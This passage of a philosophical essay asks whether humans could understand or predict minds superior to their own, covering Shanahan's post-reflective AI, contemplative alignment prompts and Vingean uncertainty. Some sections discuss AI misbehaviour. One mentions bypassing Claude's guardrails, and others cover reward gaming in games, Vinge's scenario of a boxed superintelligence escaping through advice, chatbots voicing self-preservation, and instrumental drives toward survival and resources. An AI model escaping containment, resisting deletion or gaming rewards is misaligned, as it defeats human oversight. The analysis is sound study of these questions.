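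Dennett is right that our puzzlement sets us apart from the monkey, but a mind can understand a question without being able to understand the answer. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat claimed that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two other such cubes, and that the same is true of all higher powers. A bright ten-year-old can understand that claim. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is over a hundred pages long and uses mathematics that few adults know. The child could grow up to study it, but Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could understand the claim and never be able to follow the proof. Similarly, if solving the problem of free will required a concept that English words cannot define, even the best possible English book on the subject might be a bad one.

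Dennett's reply also covers only the questions we can ask. The physicist David Wolpert considers what may lie beyond them in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He points out that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question at all. Asking and answering questions may be only one of many ways a mind can engage with the world, and the others may be as far beyond us as questions are beyond the paramecium.

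In an excerpt from a related essay on the Santa Fe Institute's website, Wolpert uses his dog to illustrate what being unable to grasp an idea might be like. The dog can see white lines slowly lengthen across the sky but presumably cannot imagine that machines make them. Nothing about the lines seems to the dog to need an explanation. People could likewise be surrounded by things they cannot understand without noticing that there is anything to explain.

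Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans cannot conceive of, because if we could describe it, we could conceive of it. Similarly, Wolpert suggests that in science, the world may fit the mathematics we can think of by lucky coincidence, or we may be unable to notice the parts that don't fit. The existence of such ideas is therefore hard to rule out, but equally hard to find evidence for. The nearest thing to evidence might be a machine that reliably did something valuable when no human could say what problem it was solving.

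### Having a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry criticise McGinn mainly for confusing two meanings of "understand". In one sense, people understand part of the world if they have a true theory of it. In the other, they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. People can have either kind of understanding without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, makes intuitive sense but is false.

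A theory can be accurate even if nobody can picture what it describes. Few people, if any, can picture a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, as they can picture an ordinary cube, but its corners and edges are easy to count correctly. An ordinary cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, and moving it one edge length in a new direction, at right angles to all its edges, forms a tesseract. The tesseract has 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. It has 32 edges, with 12 from each position and 8 traced by the moving corners.

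Quantum mechanics is a more important case. It predicts experimental results extremely accurately, but even physicists find it hard to make sense of a particle that seems to be in two places at once. Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn and Chomsky would say that humans are closed to the quantum world. If so, then humans can have a successful science of something they are closed to. If not, then our bewilderment about consciousness is only weak evidence that we are closed to it, since quantum mechanics bewilders us too.

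This is a strong objection to McGinn, because most of his evidence is that the problems feel baffling. It is less reassuring to people who hope to understand a superior mind. Suppose a machine wrote down a true theory of matter that engineers used to build excellent batteries but nobody could make sense of. By Vlerick and Boudry's definition, people would not be cognitively closed to the facts the theory described, but they still would not understand it the way one physicist understands another's theory.

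Another reply is that tools extend what people can understand. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or X-rays, but instruments turn them into pictures and numbers we can read. In the same way, writing extends memory, mathematical notation extends reasoning, and computers run climate models that no unaided brain could. People can also understand more together than alone. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

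Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine these aids without any obvious limit, so anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent should show that no combination would bring us closer to solving it. They don't expect science to stop abruptly. If there is a limit, they think progress would more likely become slower and more expensive, a possibility the physicist Max Planck had already described.

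The challenge is hard to meet, but whether it succeeds depends on what we count as an aid. Suppose AI systems replaced the thousand scientists on a project one at a time, until the only person left was someone who read the final report. The project as a whole would have at least as much knowledge as before. But at some point people would have stopped understanding the work, even if no single replacement made the difference. The argument from tools therefore gives a good reason to think that a civilization with AI could acquire almost any knowledge, but it doesn't show that the people in it would understand that knowledge.

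Wolpert also asks whether tools give us new kinds of ability or only more of the kinds we already have. A radio telescope detects waves that no eye can see, but astronomers can use it only because its data can be turned into images and graphs. Likewise, a thinking tool can help someone understand an idea only if it produces something a human mind can grasp.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any being could explain.

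Part of his support comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if someone gave it a description of that machine. Any two universal machines can compute exactly the same things, given enough time and memory. An old laptop with enough storage could eventually do everything a modern data centre does. In outline, Deutsch's reasoning runs as follows:

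1. Every mind is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any physical system.
2. So a superior mind cannot compute anything that a universal computer could not.
3. Humans can carry out any computation too, with the help of paper or machines.
4. The superior mind's only advantages would therefore be speed and memory, and people can add these by using computers.
5. So humans could in principle understand any explanation that the superior mind could give.

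The last step does not follow from the theory of computation, because someone could execute a superintelligence's program by hand without understanding the computation.

Chalmers makes a relevant point in his reply to Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that a Turing machine can never create a machine that computes more than Turing machines can. Bringsjord thought that superintelligence would require this greater power, so a series of ordinary AI systems could never reach it. He also held that human minds already have this power, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

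Chalmers replied that intelligence depends on more than computational class, meaning the range of things a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. If human minds belong to the same class as Turing's machines, so do the minds of mice, apes and Einstein. Minds in that class differ enormously in intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it. Chalmers added that if nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, a machine that could observe and manipulate them might use them to build something more powerful than itself. The theory of computation rules this out only for a machine restricted to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs.

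The same reply weakens Deutsch's argument. Two minds could belong to the same computational class without one being able to understand the other. Mice, people and far greater minds could all be in one class, for example, even though no mouse will ever understand relativity.

Deutsch reasonably answers that a universal computer can simulate a mouse, but the mouse is not universal. Most people can learn to follow an arbitrary list of instructions, and a mouse can't. This difference is important, but a programmable calculator is universal too, if someone keeps adding memory, and it can't create explanations. Deutsch accepts that a computer also needs the right program to create explanations, and he thinks humans have that program. His conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a mind able to create explanations at all can in principle create every explanation there is. This may be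 true, but it doesn't follow from Turing's result.

Wolpert's doubts extend to mathematics itself. He calls human language horribly limited, and mathematicians write all their proofs and definitions as finite strings of symbols, much like sentences. He asks whether this finite form is a feature of mathematical reality or only of creatures who communicate as we do. If it comes only from how we communicate, Deutsch's theory of what any mind can compute might itself be an example of our limits.

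This worry is less serious if the machines are digital computers. Everything such a machine computes, including its thinking, is a process on finite strings of symbols, and engineers could in principle write all of it down. The record might be far too long for anyone to read, but that would be a practical problem, not the absolute barrier that Wolpert has in mind.

### Within a lifetime

Practical problems of this sort can still keep people from grasping an idea. Suppose a machine produces a proof of ten million lines, each simple enough for a mathematician to check in a minute. A mathematician who spent 2,000 hours a year on it would check 120,000 lines a year and need about 83 years to finish. Nothing about the proof is beyond human understanding in Deutsch's sense, but checking it would take longer than a working life, and the mathematician would forget most of it before reaching the end.

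A team of 84 could finish in a year, but no member would have read more than about 1.2% of the proof. If the machine produced one such proof a day, keeping up would take about 30,000 full-time readers. A proof-checking program could check the proofs much faster, and people would then have good reason to believe the results without any idea why they were true.

People don't always have to repeat the machine's work, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A maze whose path forks 30 times has about a billion possible routes, but someone with directions to the exit can test the directions by making 30 turns. Finding the exit without directions can take far longer because the search includes wrong routes.

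Arithmetic provides an example. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes 24 attempts if you divide it by each prime number in turn, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference is much greater for larger numbers. A patient person could multiply two 300-digit primes by hand in a few weeks, but no known method would let ordinary computers recover the two primes from a typical product of that size in any reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that are easy to check but unavoidably hard to find, which is roughly the conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

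So humans could benefit from a much better mind's discoveries without being able to make them. This works only when the answer comes with something short to check. If a machine produces a 480-kilometre delivery route with 20 stops, the driver can easily check the length by adding up the distances. Checking that no shorter route exists may be much harder, because 20 stops can be visited in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Good algorithms avoid trying most of them, but the driver still can't confirm that the route is the shortest just by looking at it. Claims that something is the best possible, or that something will never happen, are often hard to check in the same way.

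Even someone who checks every step of an answer may not grasp the idea behind it. Take the fact that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof by algebra starts from the first case, 1 = 1², and then adds the next odd number:

*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

A student can verify this line and accept the conclusion without seeing why it should be true. A square of dots with *n* dots on each side shows why. Making the next larger square takes another row along one side, another column along an adjacent side and one dot in the corner, which is 2*n* + 1 dots in all. Each odd number is the number of dots in an L-shaped border around the previous square. A student who sees this can also work out how many dots it takes to enlarge a cube, which the algebra alone might not suggest.

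Not every proof has a picture like this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Other people have since confirmed the result, but many mathematicians were disappointed because a long list of cases doesn't give a simple reason why the number is four. A superior mind might see a reason that we have missed, or hold all the cases in mind at once and find them as obvious as we find the dots. Players have sometimes learned new ideas from game-playing programs, but the programs didn't have to explain their moves.

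### Bigger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram considers which ideas a larger mind could hold. He agrees that computational class cannot separate better minds from worse ones, because even very simple systems can carry out any computation. In his view, brains have the more limited task of reducing a great deal of sensory information to a few decisions, and they need shortcuts to do that in time.

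For many processes, the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. But even these processes always contain some regularities that let an observer jump ahead, as astronomers do when they calculate where a planet will be in fifty years. Wolfram thinks that our concepts correspond to such regularities, and that a larger brain could use more of them.

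Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. A present-day neural network can easily form millions of clusters of activity that might count as concepts, and most of them have no name in any language. Wolfram leaves open how many are useful ideas and how many are only ways of compressing data at one point in one network. Quadcopters are a clearer example of our brains running out of capacity. People can fly helicopters, but they never managed to fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the control.

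Wolfram expects a larger brain to follow more deeply nested sentences, keep track of more complicated social relations and notice analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn. By Shanahan's test, these would be differences in size. Wolfram's own experience suggests that more abstract ideas, too, are usually similar in kind to familiar ones. Once he understands one, he finds that familiar ways of reasoning apply to it, and teaching has made ordinary some parts of his programming language that users once found obscure. He describes one possible difference in kind, a mind whose trains of thought branch and merge instead of forming a single stream. Such a mind would need a different architecture, not just more neurons added to a human brain.

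Wolfram suspects that some things are beyond every mind that works like a brain, whatever its size. His example is combinators, a notation in which even addition becomes a pattern of abstract symbols with no connection to anything familiar. People can use computers to work with combinators, but hardly anyone can think in them. If he is right, a superintelligence that worked like a brain might also need computers to work with them. He is speculating from his experience with software and from what happens as neural networks grow, and he can't test the idea on a mind larger than ours.

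He expects that a bigger brain could explain its thoughts to us at least roughly, as an adult explains things to a five-year-old. He also compares us to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". The dog learns nothing about philosophy from those words, whereas a five-year-old who hears that the moon pulls on the sea learns something true about the tides. Which of them we would resemble depends on whether the larger mind's ideas have simpler versions that use concepts we already have.

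## Is Shanahan's mind without a self an intelligible example?

Shanahan describes a superior mind that differs from ours mainly in that it doesn't divide the world into itself and everything else, a difference that is easy to put into words. He thinks this may be the only meaningful idea we can form of a mind free of the limits of human cognitive architecture. The title of his 2012 paper, "Satori Before Singularity", uses the Zen Buddhist word for awakening.

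Shanahan first asks where merely human progress would end. He imagines a society of human-level AIs in a virtual world, living much faster than real time and with no shortages. They could develop science and technology for a very long time without any change in how their minds work, as people have done for thousands of years. He thinks even this society would face a limit, which people already meet when they think about their own minds.

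### From infants to sceptics

Shanahan classifies minds by how they handle the difference between how things seem and how things are. A non-reflective mind cannot draw this distinction. He puts human infants in this group, along with many, perhaps all, other animals.

A pre-reflective mind can draw this distinction. Here Shanahan borrows from Davidson's 1982 essay "Rational Animals", which describes rational creatures as forming and testing hypotheses and acting for reasons. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires knowing that beliefs can be false. A man who expects to find a coin in his pocket and finds it empty is surprised because he realizes his belief was false. Davidson argued that only creatures with language can think in this way. Shanahan uses Davidson's description of rationality without committing himself to the claim about language.

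Anyone who knows they can be wrong about a coin can also wonder whether they are wrong about everything, and a reflective person does. Like René Descartes, she imagines that the objects around her are illusions and her memories are false, until she is certain only that this doubt is occurring and that she is having it. Shanahan calls this the Cartesian thought. He finds the same worry in Plato and in the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who dreamed that he was a butterfly, so it is not unique to modern Europe.

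The Cartesian thought separates the thinker from the world, and it then seems urgent to ask how the two are related. The mind–body problem is one form of this question. Most people who encounter it soon put it aside, but Shanahan thinks they still live with the division, in that they have a story about their past, plans for their future and a fear of death. He therefore treats the division as part of how human minds work rather than a mistake that only philosophers make.

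### A habit of thought

McGinn thinks we haven't solved the mind–body problem because we lack the necessary concepts, whereas Shanahan blames our habit of expecting certain questions to have factual answers. When people disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, they can examine the plant or agree on a definition. No observation seems to settle "What is consciousness?", even though it looks like the same sort of question, and a new definition would satisfy nobody. Saying that there is no fact of the matter doesn't help either, because that is just another answer to the same question.

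Shanahan thinks the way out is to understand why the question arose and then stop asking it. He calls this the post-reflective condition and finds it in Wittgenstein's later work. Wittgenstein wrote that a private sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either". Shanahan reads the remark as ruling out both possible answers so that the reader gives up the question. Zen teachers use a similar method. In one puzzle, a man hangs from a branch by his teeth while someone below asks him a fundamental question about Buddhism. If he says nothing, he avoids the question, and if he answers, he falls to his death.

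Bertrand Russell complained that Wittgenstein seemed to have grown tired of serious thinking and invented a doctrine that made it unnecessary. Shanahan admits that post-reflective silence is hard to distinguish from the silence of a child who has never thought about the matter. The two can still differ. Someone who knows the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses will not try, and neither will someone who has never heard of the problem, but only the first understands why trying is pointless. But Wittgenstein offers no such proof about consciousness, so a person who is still puzzled by it can reasonably suspect that the post-reflective mind has lost interest in a good question.

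### Minds that split and merge

Shanahan thinks a strong sense of being one continuing self is built into humans, because evolution gave us brains that promote the survival of a single body. He allows that a few people may have overcome it after decades of mental training, but the evidence is scarce and hard to check. One possible case is Thích Quảng Đức, a Vietnamese monk who remained composed as he burned himself to death in protest. However, a martyr who believes in rebirth may still believe that his self will survive.

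A machine need not have this biological inheritance. To show what a mind without it might be like, Shanahan uses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about intelligent creatures that often split and merge. Each creature produced by a split has all the memories and other psychological characteristics of the original, and a merged creature keeps as much as possible of both earlier lives.

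Suppose Ada splits in two, and one of the resulting creatures merges with Ben. The merged creature remembers learning to swim both as Ada and as Ben, while the other creature from the split remembers Ada's lesson just as well. If either of them thinks "I learned to swim in that lake," the "I" no longer refers to a single life. Campbell concludes that such creatures could not have first-person thoughts.

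Shanahan's argument requires the splitting and merging to be frequent. But he doubts that creatures interrupted so often could think very well, since a mathematician who merged with a stranger after every line could never finish a proof. He changes the example so that each creature has a stable period between events, long enough for a connected series of thoughts. During that period it might think "I", but the word would refer to something that would soon cease to exist.

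These creatures could do science together, so they could also wonder whether everything they believe is false. Shanahan thinks they would more naturally conclude "there is thought", a phrase of Russell's that does not mention a thinker, rather than Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

Software makes the example more plausible, because copying and joining stored memories is easier than splitting and joining bodies. Shanahan doesn't say how a merger would work. If one creature trusts a neighbour and the other fears him, somebody has to decide how the merged creature will feel about him.

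The example shows how an intelligent mind might do without a lasting self, but it is less clear that this would free it from the puzzle about consciousness. The creatures could observe that there is pain and that there are circuits, and ask how the two are related, without supposing that the pain belongs to anyone. Giving up the self is evidently not enough to make someone post-reflective. David Hume and several later philosophers failed to find a lasting self in human beings, and Shanahan notes in his 2025 paper that analytic philosophers who reach this point typically carry on with metaphysics as before, though he names Wittgenstein as an exception.

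### Superior but not more intelligent

Chalmers finds it striking that these superior minds hold the views Shanahan is most sympathetic to. By the same reasoning, he jokes, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists". He thinks they are more likely to have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated, and he hopes they might make progress on consciousness even if the problem is too hard for humans.

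The joke is a little unfair, because Shanahan gives a reason for his prediction. Machines could lack the biology that makes humans so attached to the self. But a dualist could argue similarly that a machine able to inspect every detail of its own circuits might be even more struck by the gap between those circuits and its experience. Neither argument shows that the machine's philosophical opinions would be correct.

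Shanahan also grants that even a human-level AI might become post-reflective, because its lack of a biological heritage, not its level of intelligence, makes the change possible. That machine would count as an AI+ by his definition, though it might be no more intelligent, by Chalmers's definition, than an average person. "Superior" here seems to mean free of a particular confusion rather than more intelligent, much as someone who loses a lifelong fear of spiders is better off but no cleverer.

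This makes the example less useful for imagining the later machines in an intelligence explosion, which would surpass us by solving problems that we can't. Shanahan attributes the human limit to a habit, so his AI+ needs no concept that we lack. We can understand it in large part because he constructs it by taking something away from a human mind, and because Buddhists and Wittgenstein had already described the result. We can even predict some of its opinions. For instance, if engineers moved it to another computer, it would not worry about whether the mind that woke up there was the same individual.

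The example shows that a mind can be easy to describe even when readers who follow the description cannot live that way. But superior minds in general might not be as easy to describe, because the paper could not have included a mind whose advantage depended on an idea no human had ever had. Shanahan accepts that we don't know whether we have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

### The only path

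Since there are so many possible minds, it may seem arbitrary to pick this one. Yudkowsky warned that two AI designs might be less like each other than a person is like a petunia, and Bostrom's paperclip maker is a well-known example of an AI with no interest in philosophy. Shanahan replies by separating intelligence from power. A stupid machine could cover the planet in paperclips by releasing tiny robots that copy themselves. Inventing new industrial processes for the job would take scientific investigation and creativity, and he thinks those may be possible only for minds with a certain kind of organization. His argument goes roughly as follows:

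1. Creative intelligence depends on coordinating a huge number of parallel processes so that they all work on one problem.
2. A system that does this forms a whole with a purpose. Events can frustrate the purpose and threaten the whole, so it is natural to speak of the system as conscious and able to suffer.
3. A conscious being that can reflect may hope to escape suffering altogether, and not only the pain it feels now.
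4. If it understands the post-reflective condition, it will want to reach it.

Shanahan concludes that the only path through the space of possible minds goes from pre-reflective to reflective to post-reflective. Some powerful machines might stay at an earlier stage forever, but a mind strictly superior to ours would have to follow this path.

The conclusion goes well beyond what the argument supports. The first step is a conjecture about how intelligence works, and the second moves quickly from having a purpose to being able to suffer. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that some minds would have a motive to become post-reflective. A machine that could rewrite its own code might prefer to delete whatever causes its suffering, which would require no philosophy. Another machine might surpass every human in mathematics and medicine and remain as puzzled by consciousness as we are.

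The argument is also hard to apply to the creatures that split and merge, because it depends on each mind being an integrated whole, and they appeal to Shanahan because they have so little lasting unity. He could answer that each creature is a whole during its stable period. But then the creature would need a reason to work for a freedom from suffering that only its successors might enjoy. A Buddhist could reply that suffering is worth ending no matter whose it is.

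### Stopping at AI+

Shanahan sees no reason to expect that a post-reflective AI+ would want to reproduce or improve itself. If this were the only possible kind of AI+, and it produced no successors, the intelligence explosion would stop before AI++. In Chalmers's terms, awakening would be a motivational defeater. According to a footnote, we may see no sign of alien civilizations because advanced beings lose the wish to colonize other worlds.

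But a mind without a self might still have this wish, even if we have no reason to expect it to. Chalmers suggested that an AI+ might refuse to build a successor because the successor would not be in its interests. A mind with no attachment to its own survival would not have that reason to refuse, so the lack of a self could remove one obstacle to an explosion. Such a mind might also have aims that are not about itself. If it wanted to eradicate malaria and a more intelligent machine could do so sooner, it would have a good reason to build one.

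Timing is another problem, as Shanahan recognizes. He doesn't tie the post-reflective condition to any level of intelligence, so machines might progress from AI+ to AI++ before any of them reached it. They might also reach it at the human level and stop there, so that there would be no AI+ in Chalmers's sense. If the path he describes is not the only one, a single machine of a different kind could continue the explosion. To stop the explosion, awakening would have to come early and to every machine able to build a better one.

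### Time and selfhood in language models

When Shanahan returned to these ideas in 2025, he could compare his imaginary creatures with real chatbots. He asks how people might talk about a chatbot's experience of time and its sense of self if they came to treat it as conscious. He wants descriptions that fit how these systems work, and says they have to be closer to poetry than to literal truth. He does not think there is a hidden fact about what being a chatbot is like.

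A language model produces text one token at a time. Its operators could pause it between two tokens for a second or a year without changing what comes next. A brain cannot stop and restart like this, since a child who paused halfway through catching a ball would drop it. The psychologist William James thought that human experience always includes a little of what has just happened and what is about to happen, unlike a glow-worm's spark, which lights up only the point it covers.

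Shanahan resists likening a language model's experience, if it had any, to the glow-worm's, because each new token depends on the conversation so far and the whole purpose of the computation is to predict what comes next. He finds a clearer difference between human experience and a model's in continuity. What a person sees now is usually very similar to what she saw a moment ago, and she notices change against that stable background, whereas a token need not resemble the one before it at all. He compares human experience to a line of pearls that vary slightly, and a chatbot's to a necklace of beads in random colours.

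It is even harder to say what the word "I" refers to. If a chatbot tells a user "I am still learning", it can't be referring only to the current conversation, because the learning would happen in later training. If it says "I was speaking figuratively", it is referring to something earlier in the same conversation. Copies of the model may also be talking to many other people, and no copy has access to the others' conversations. Shanahan contrasts this with the film *Her*, in which an AI called Samantha can tell the hero that she is talking to 8,316 other people and in love with hundreds of them.

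Users can also copy a conversation, edit it, join it to another and continue the result with a different model. Shanahan refers to Campbell's creatures, and the resemblance is close because, if a chatbot has a self that lasts for one conversation, people can already split and merge that self with ordinary software. He examines every candidate for the chatbot's self, from the hardware to the single conversation, and finds that none holds up. He hopes that seeing this will also weaken our belief in a solid human self.

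Chatbots are also a partial test of his 2012 idea. They have no biological heritage, so they should lack the habit of thinking in terms of a self if biology is its only source. Yet they constantly say "I", and some profess a desire for self-preservation. In his 2024 paper, Shanahan treats such statements from simple chatbots as role play, because a chatbot with no body or personal history has no self worth preserving. Chatbots learned this role from human writing, so machines can evidently inherit our way of talking about the self from our culture, without our biology. Engineers who wanted a machine that naturally concluded "there is thought" might have to train it on something other than human books, and it would then lack most of the knowledge in them.

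Chatbots can talk about having no self if someone encourages them. Shanahan includes excerpts from a conversation in which Claude calls itself "a flickering pattern" that dissolves after each interaction. These excerpts don't independently support his view, because he began the conversation by getting around some of the model's guardrails, and Claude had learned from a great deal of philosophy, including Buddhist texts. He says readers need not take the excerpts as reports of a real inner life.

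His analysis covers only chatbots like those of early 2024, and he deliberately leaves out tools and memory that lasts across conversations. Many later systems have such memory. Shanahan had suggested in 2024 that a longer life and lasting memory might make it more reasonable to speak of an AI's self. If so, developers may be moving away from the mind he described in 2012 because an assistant that remembers its user is more useful.

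### Contemplative AI

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose using similar ideas to make AI safer. Their four principles come mainly from Buddhism. Mindfulness means that a system monitors its own thinking, and emptiness means that it treats its beliefs and goals as provisional. Non-duality means that it sees no fundamental boundary between itself and others, and boundless care means that it is concerned for the suffering of all beings. They hope that a machine with no deep division between its own welfare and everyone else's would have little reason to compete with people. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence that non-dual insight makes even humans kinder.

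Laukkonen and colleagues expect an awakened machine to keep becoming more capable. They cite a proposal that care drives intelligence, because a mind that wants to relieve more suffering has to understand more of the world. On this view, awakening could speed up an intelligence explosion, whereas Shanahan thought awakening might end one.

They tested the principles by adding instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It answered 100 potentially harmful requests under seven conditions, and received these average safety scores out of 100:

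| Instructions added to the request | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflection on its own assumptions | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. But GPT-4o also graded the answers, and 40% of the weight went to wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance. If those three ratings alone rose by about 38 points each, the total would rise by the full 15 points, so a warmer tone could in principle explain the whole improvement. The non-duality instructions told the model that harming others harms everyone, and asked it to consider the well-being of all involved. Laukkonen and colleagues did not include a condition that simply asked the model to avoid harm, so the test can't show whether non-duality adds anything to ordinary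 moral advice. The weak result for emptiness is not surprising, since those instructions told the model to treat its rules as flexible guidelines.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested a 171-word prompt based on the same principles on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered a survey about reality, knowledge and human nature with and without the prompt, and the prompt shifted more than half of the positions in the survey. It made the models more likely to endorse relative truth and a conscious nature, and less likely to say that humans are innately inclined to evil. The paper also reports that the prompt made the models safer.

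The largest changes matched the outlook in the prompt, so they may show only that a model can answer from a point of view it has just been given. In 2012 Shanahan distinguished people who understand the post-reflective condition only intellectually from people who have "metabolized" it. A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged and affects the model only while the prompt is present, which is very different from the reorganization of the mind that Shanahan meant.

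Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had six of the models talk to themselves for 60 messages. Several drifted into a state of profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, which Anthropic first reported in Claude and calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. The models gave their most aligned responses after reaching it. They had learned from a large amount of human spiritual writing, and two agreeable assistants may simply encourage each other, so the drift need not mean that the models had started along Shanahan's single path. Ko and Geiping had earlier found that such conversations settle into patterns that differ from model to model.

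Experiments on a system's behavior would be more informative than its statements about the self. For example, researchers could tell an agent that they were about to delete it and that another copy would finish its work, then see whether it tried to stop them.

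## What can we predict about a mind that outthinks us?

Researchers can threaten one of today's agents with deletion and watch what it does. Until somebody builds a mind far beyond ours, they can only predict its behaviour from what they know now. Vernor Vinge thought that prediction fails for such a mind.

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of planning a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. He submitted a similar story to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't give a character a cleverer plan than the author can think of. Vinge came to believe that forecasters are in the same position, because once greater minds drive events, what happens next depends on ideas that forecasters can't have.

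In an email debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge put the claim more cautiously, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". That leaves room for partial understanding, and Hal Finney argued that even insects have some understanding of us. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it instinctively avoids large animals, including people, who may be a threat to it. Finney thought we might predict a superior mind in the same rough way. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because a butterfly that can dodge a net still can't foresee that a farmer is about to plough up the meadow.

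### Outcomes without moves

Yudkowsky accepts that we can't foresee a superior mind's exact actions but argues that we can still know something about it. Once Deep Blue played chess better than its programmers, they could no longer foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win and probably would. As a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its moves but more sure that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

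The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, puts numbers on the second half of this claim. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For players with equal ratings, *D* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about nine points when trailing by 400 and about one when trailing by 800.

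A player facing a much stronger opponent can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't say what he will play next. If she has a 50% chance of guessing each of his moves, her chance of guessing 40 in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

A chess player weaker than Deep Blue can't foresee a whole game against it, but she couldn't foresee one against an equal either. Yudkowsky illustrates what is different about playing Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. The player estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue chooses at random according to her estimates. Her forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one from Deep Blue is probably a good move whose purpose she missed.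 Her knowledge of Deep Blue is mostly about the outcome of its moves, which no list of probabilities for the next move includes.

A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who worked through one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its thinking. Another computer could run the program fast enough, but people would then learn the move from a machine that plays as well as Deep Blue.

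### What such a forecast needs

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn but is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, being good at planning, and knowing the city. Chess meets similar conditions unusually well because the rules define winning, past results measure skill, and nothing outside the board affects the game.

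With machines, even the goal can be uncertain. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles and collect points without finishing the race. Another system learned to gather apples while monsters attacked it, and picked up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields where there were no monsters. Nothing it did during training would have shown an observer that it wanted shields for anything but safety. Anyone who based predictions on the designers' intended goals would have been wrong about both systems.

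Skill is also hard to measure outside games. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story in which a character explains that an Elo lead sums up many small differences in skill, weighted by the positions that arise when two people play. A chess rating therefore measures little besides skill at chess. We can't calculate a similar rating for superintelligences against governments, because we have no record of hundreds of contests between them.

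No mind, however intelligent, could predict some outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk, and no intelligence could predict where the ball will go next. A player who can nudge the ball at every bounce doesn't need to predict so far ahead, so how much a superior mind could achieve depends on how often it can intervene.

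Vinge's own forecasts show why these conditions matter. In 1993 he argued that people could not safely keep a superior mind locked up and take its advice. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so has almost two years to think during each minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find some "helpful advice" that also led to escape. So the writer who did most to spread the idea that prediction fails predicted the outcome here, though he didn't say what the advice would be. His prediction assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that some piece of advice would work. If the jailers ignored all advice, the extra thinking time wouldn't help the prisoner escape, but the jailers would also have no reason to keep the prisoner.

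### Survival and resources

We may be able to predict some of a mind's behaviour without knowing its goal. Suppose, as Arbital suggests, that explorers found a huge alien machine. If it had superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for, since many different purposes require power.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applied this idea to minds, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to turn their goals into a precise measure of success, unless someone deliberately counteracts these tendencies. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Commonly listed subgoals include staying in operation, becoming more capable,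 acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals. An AI that cares only about proving theorems could use money to hire mathematicians or buy computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

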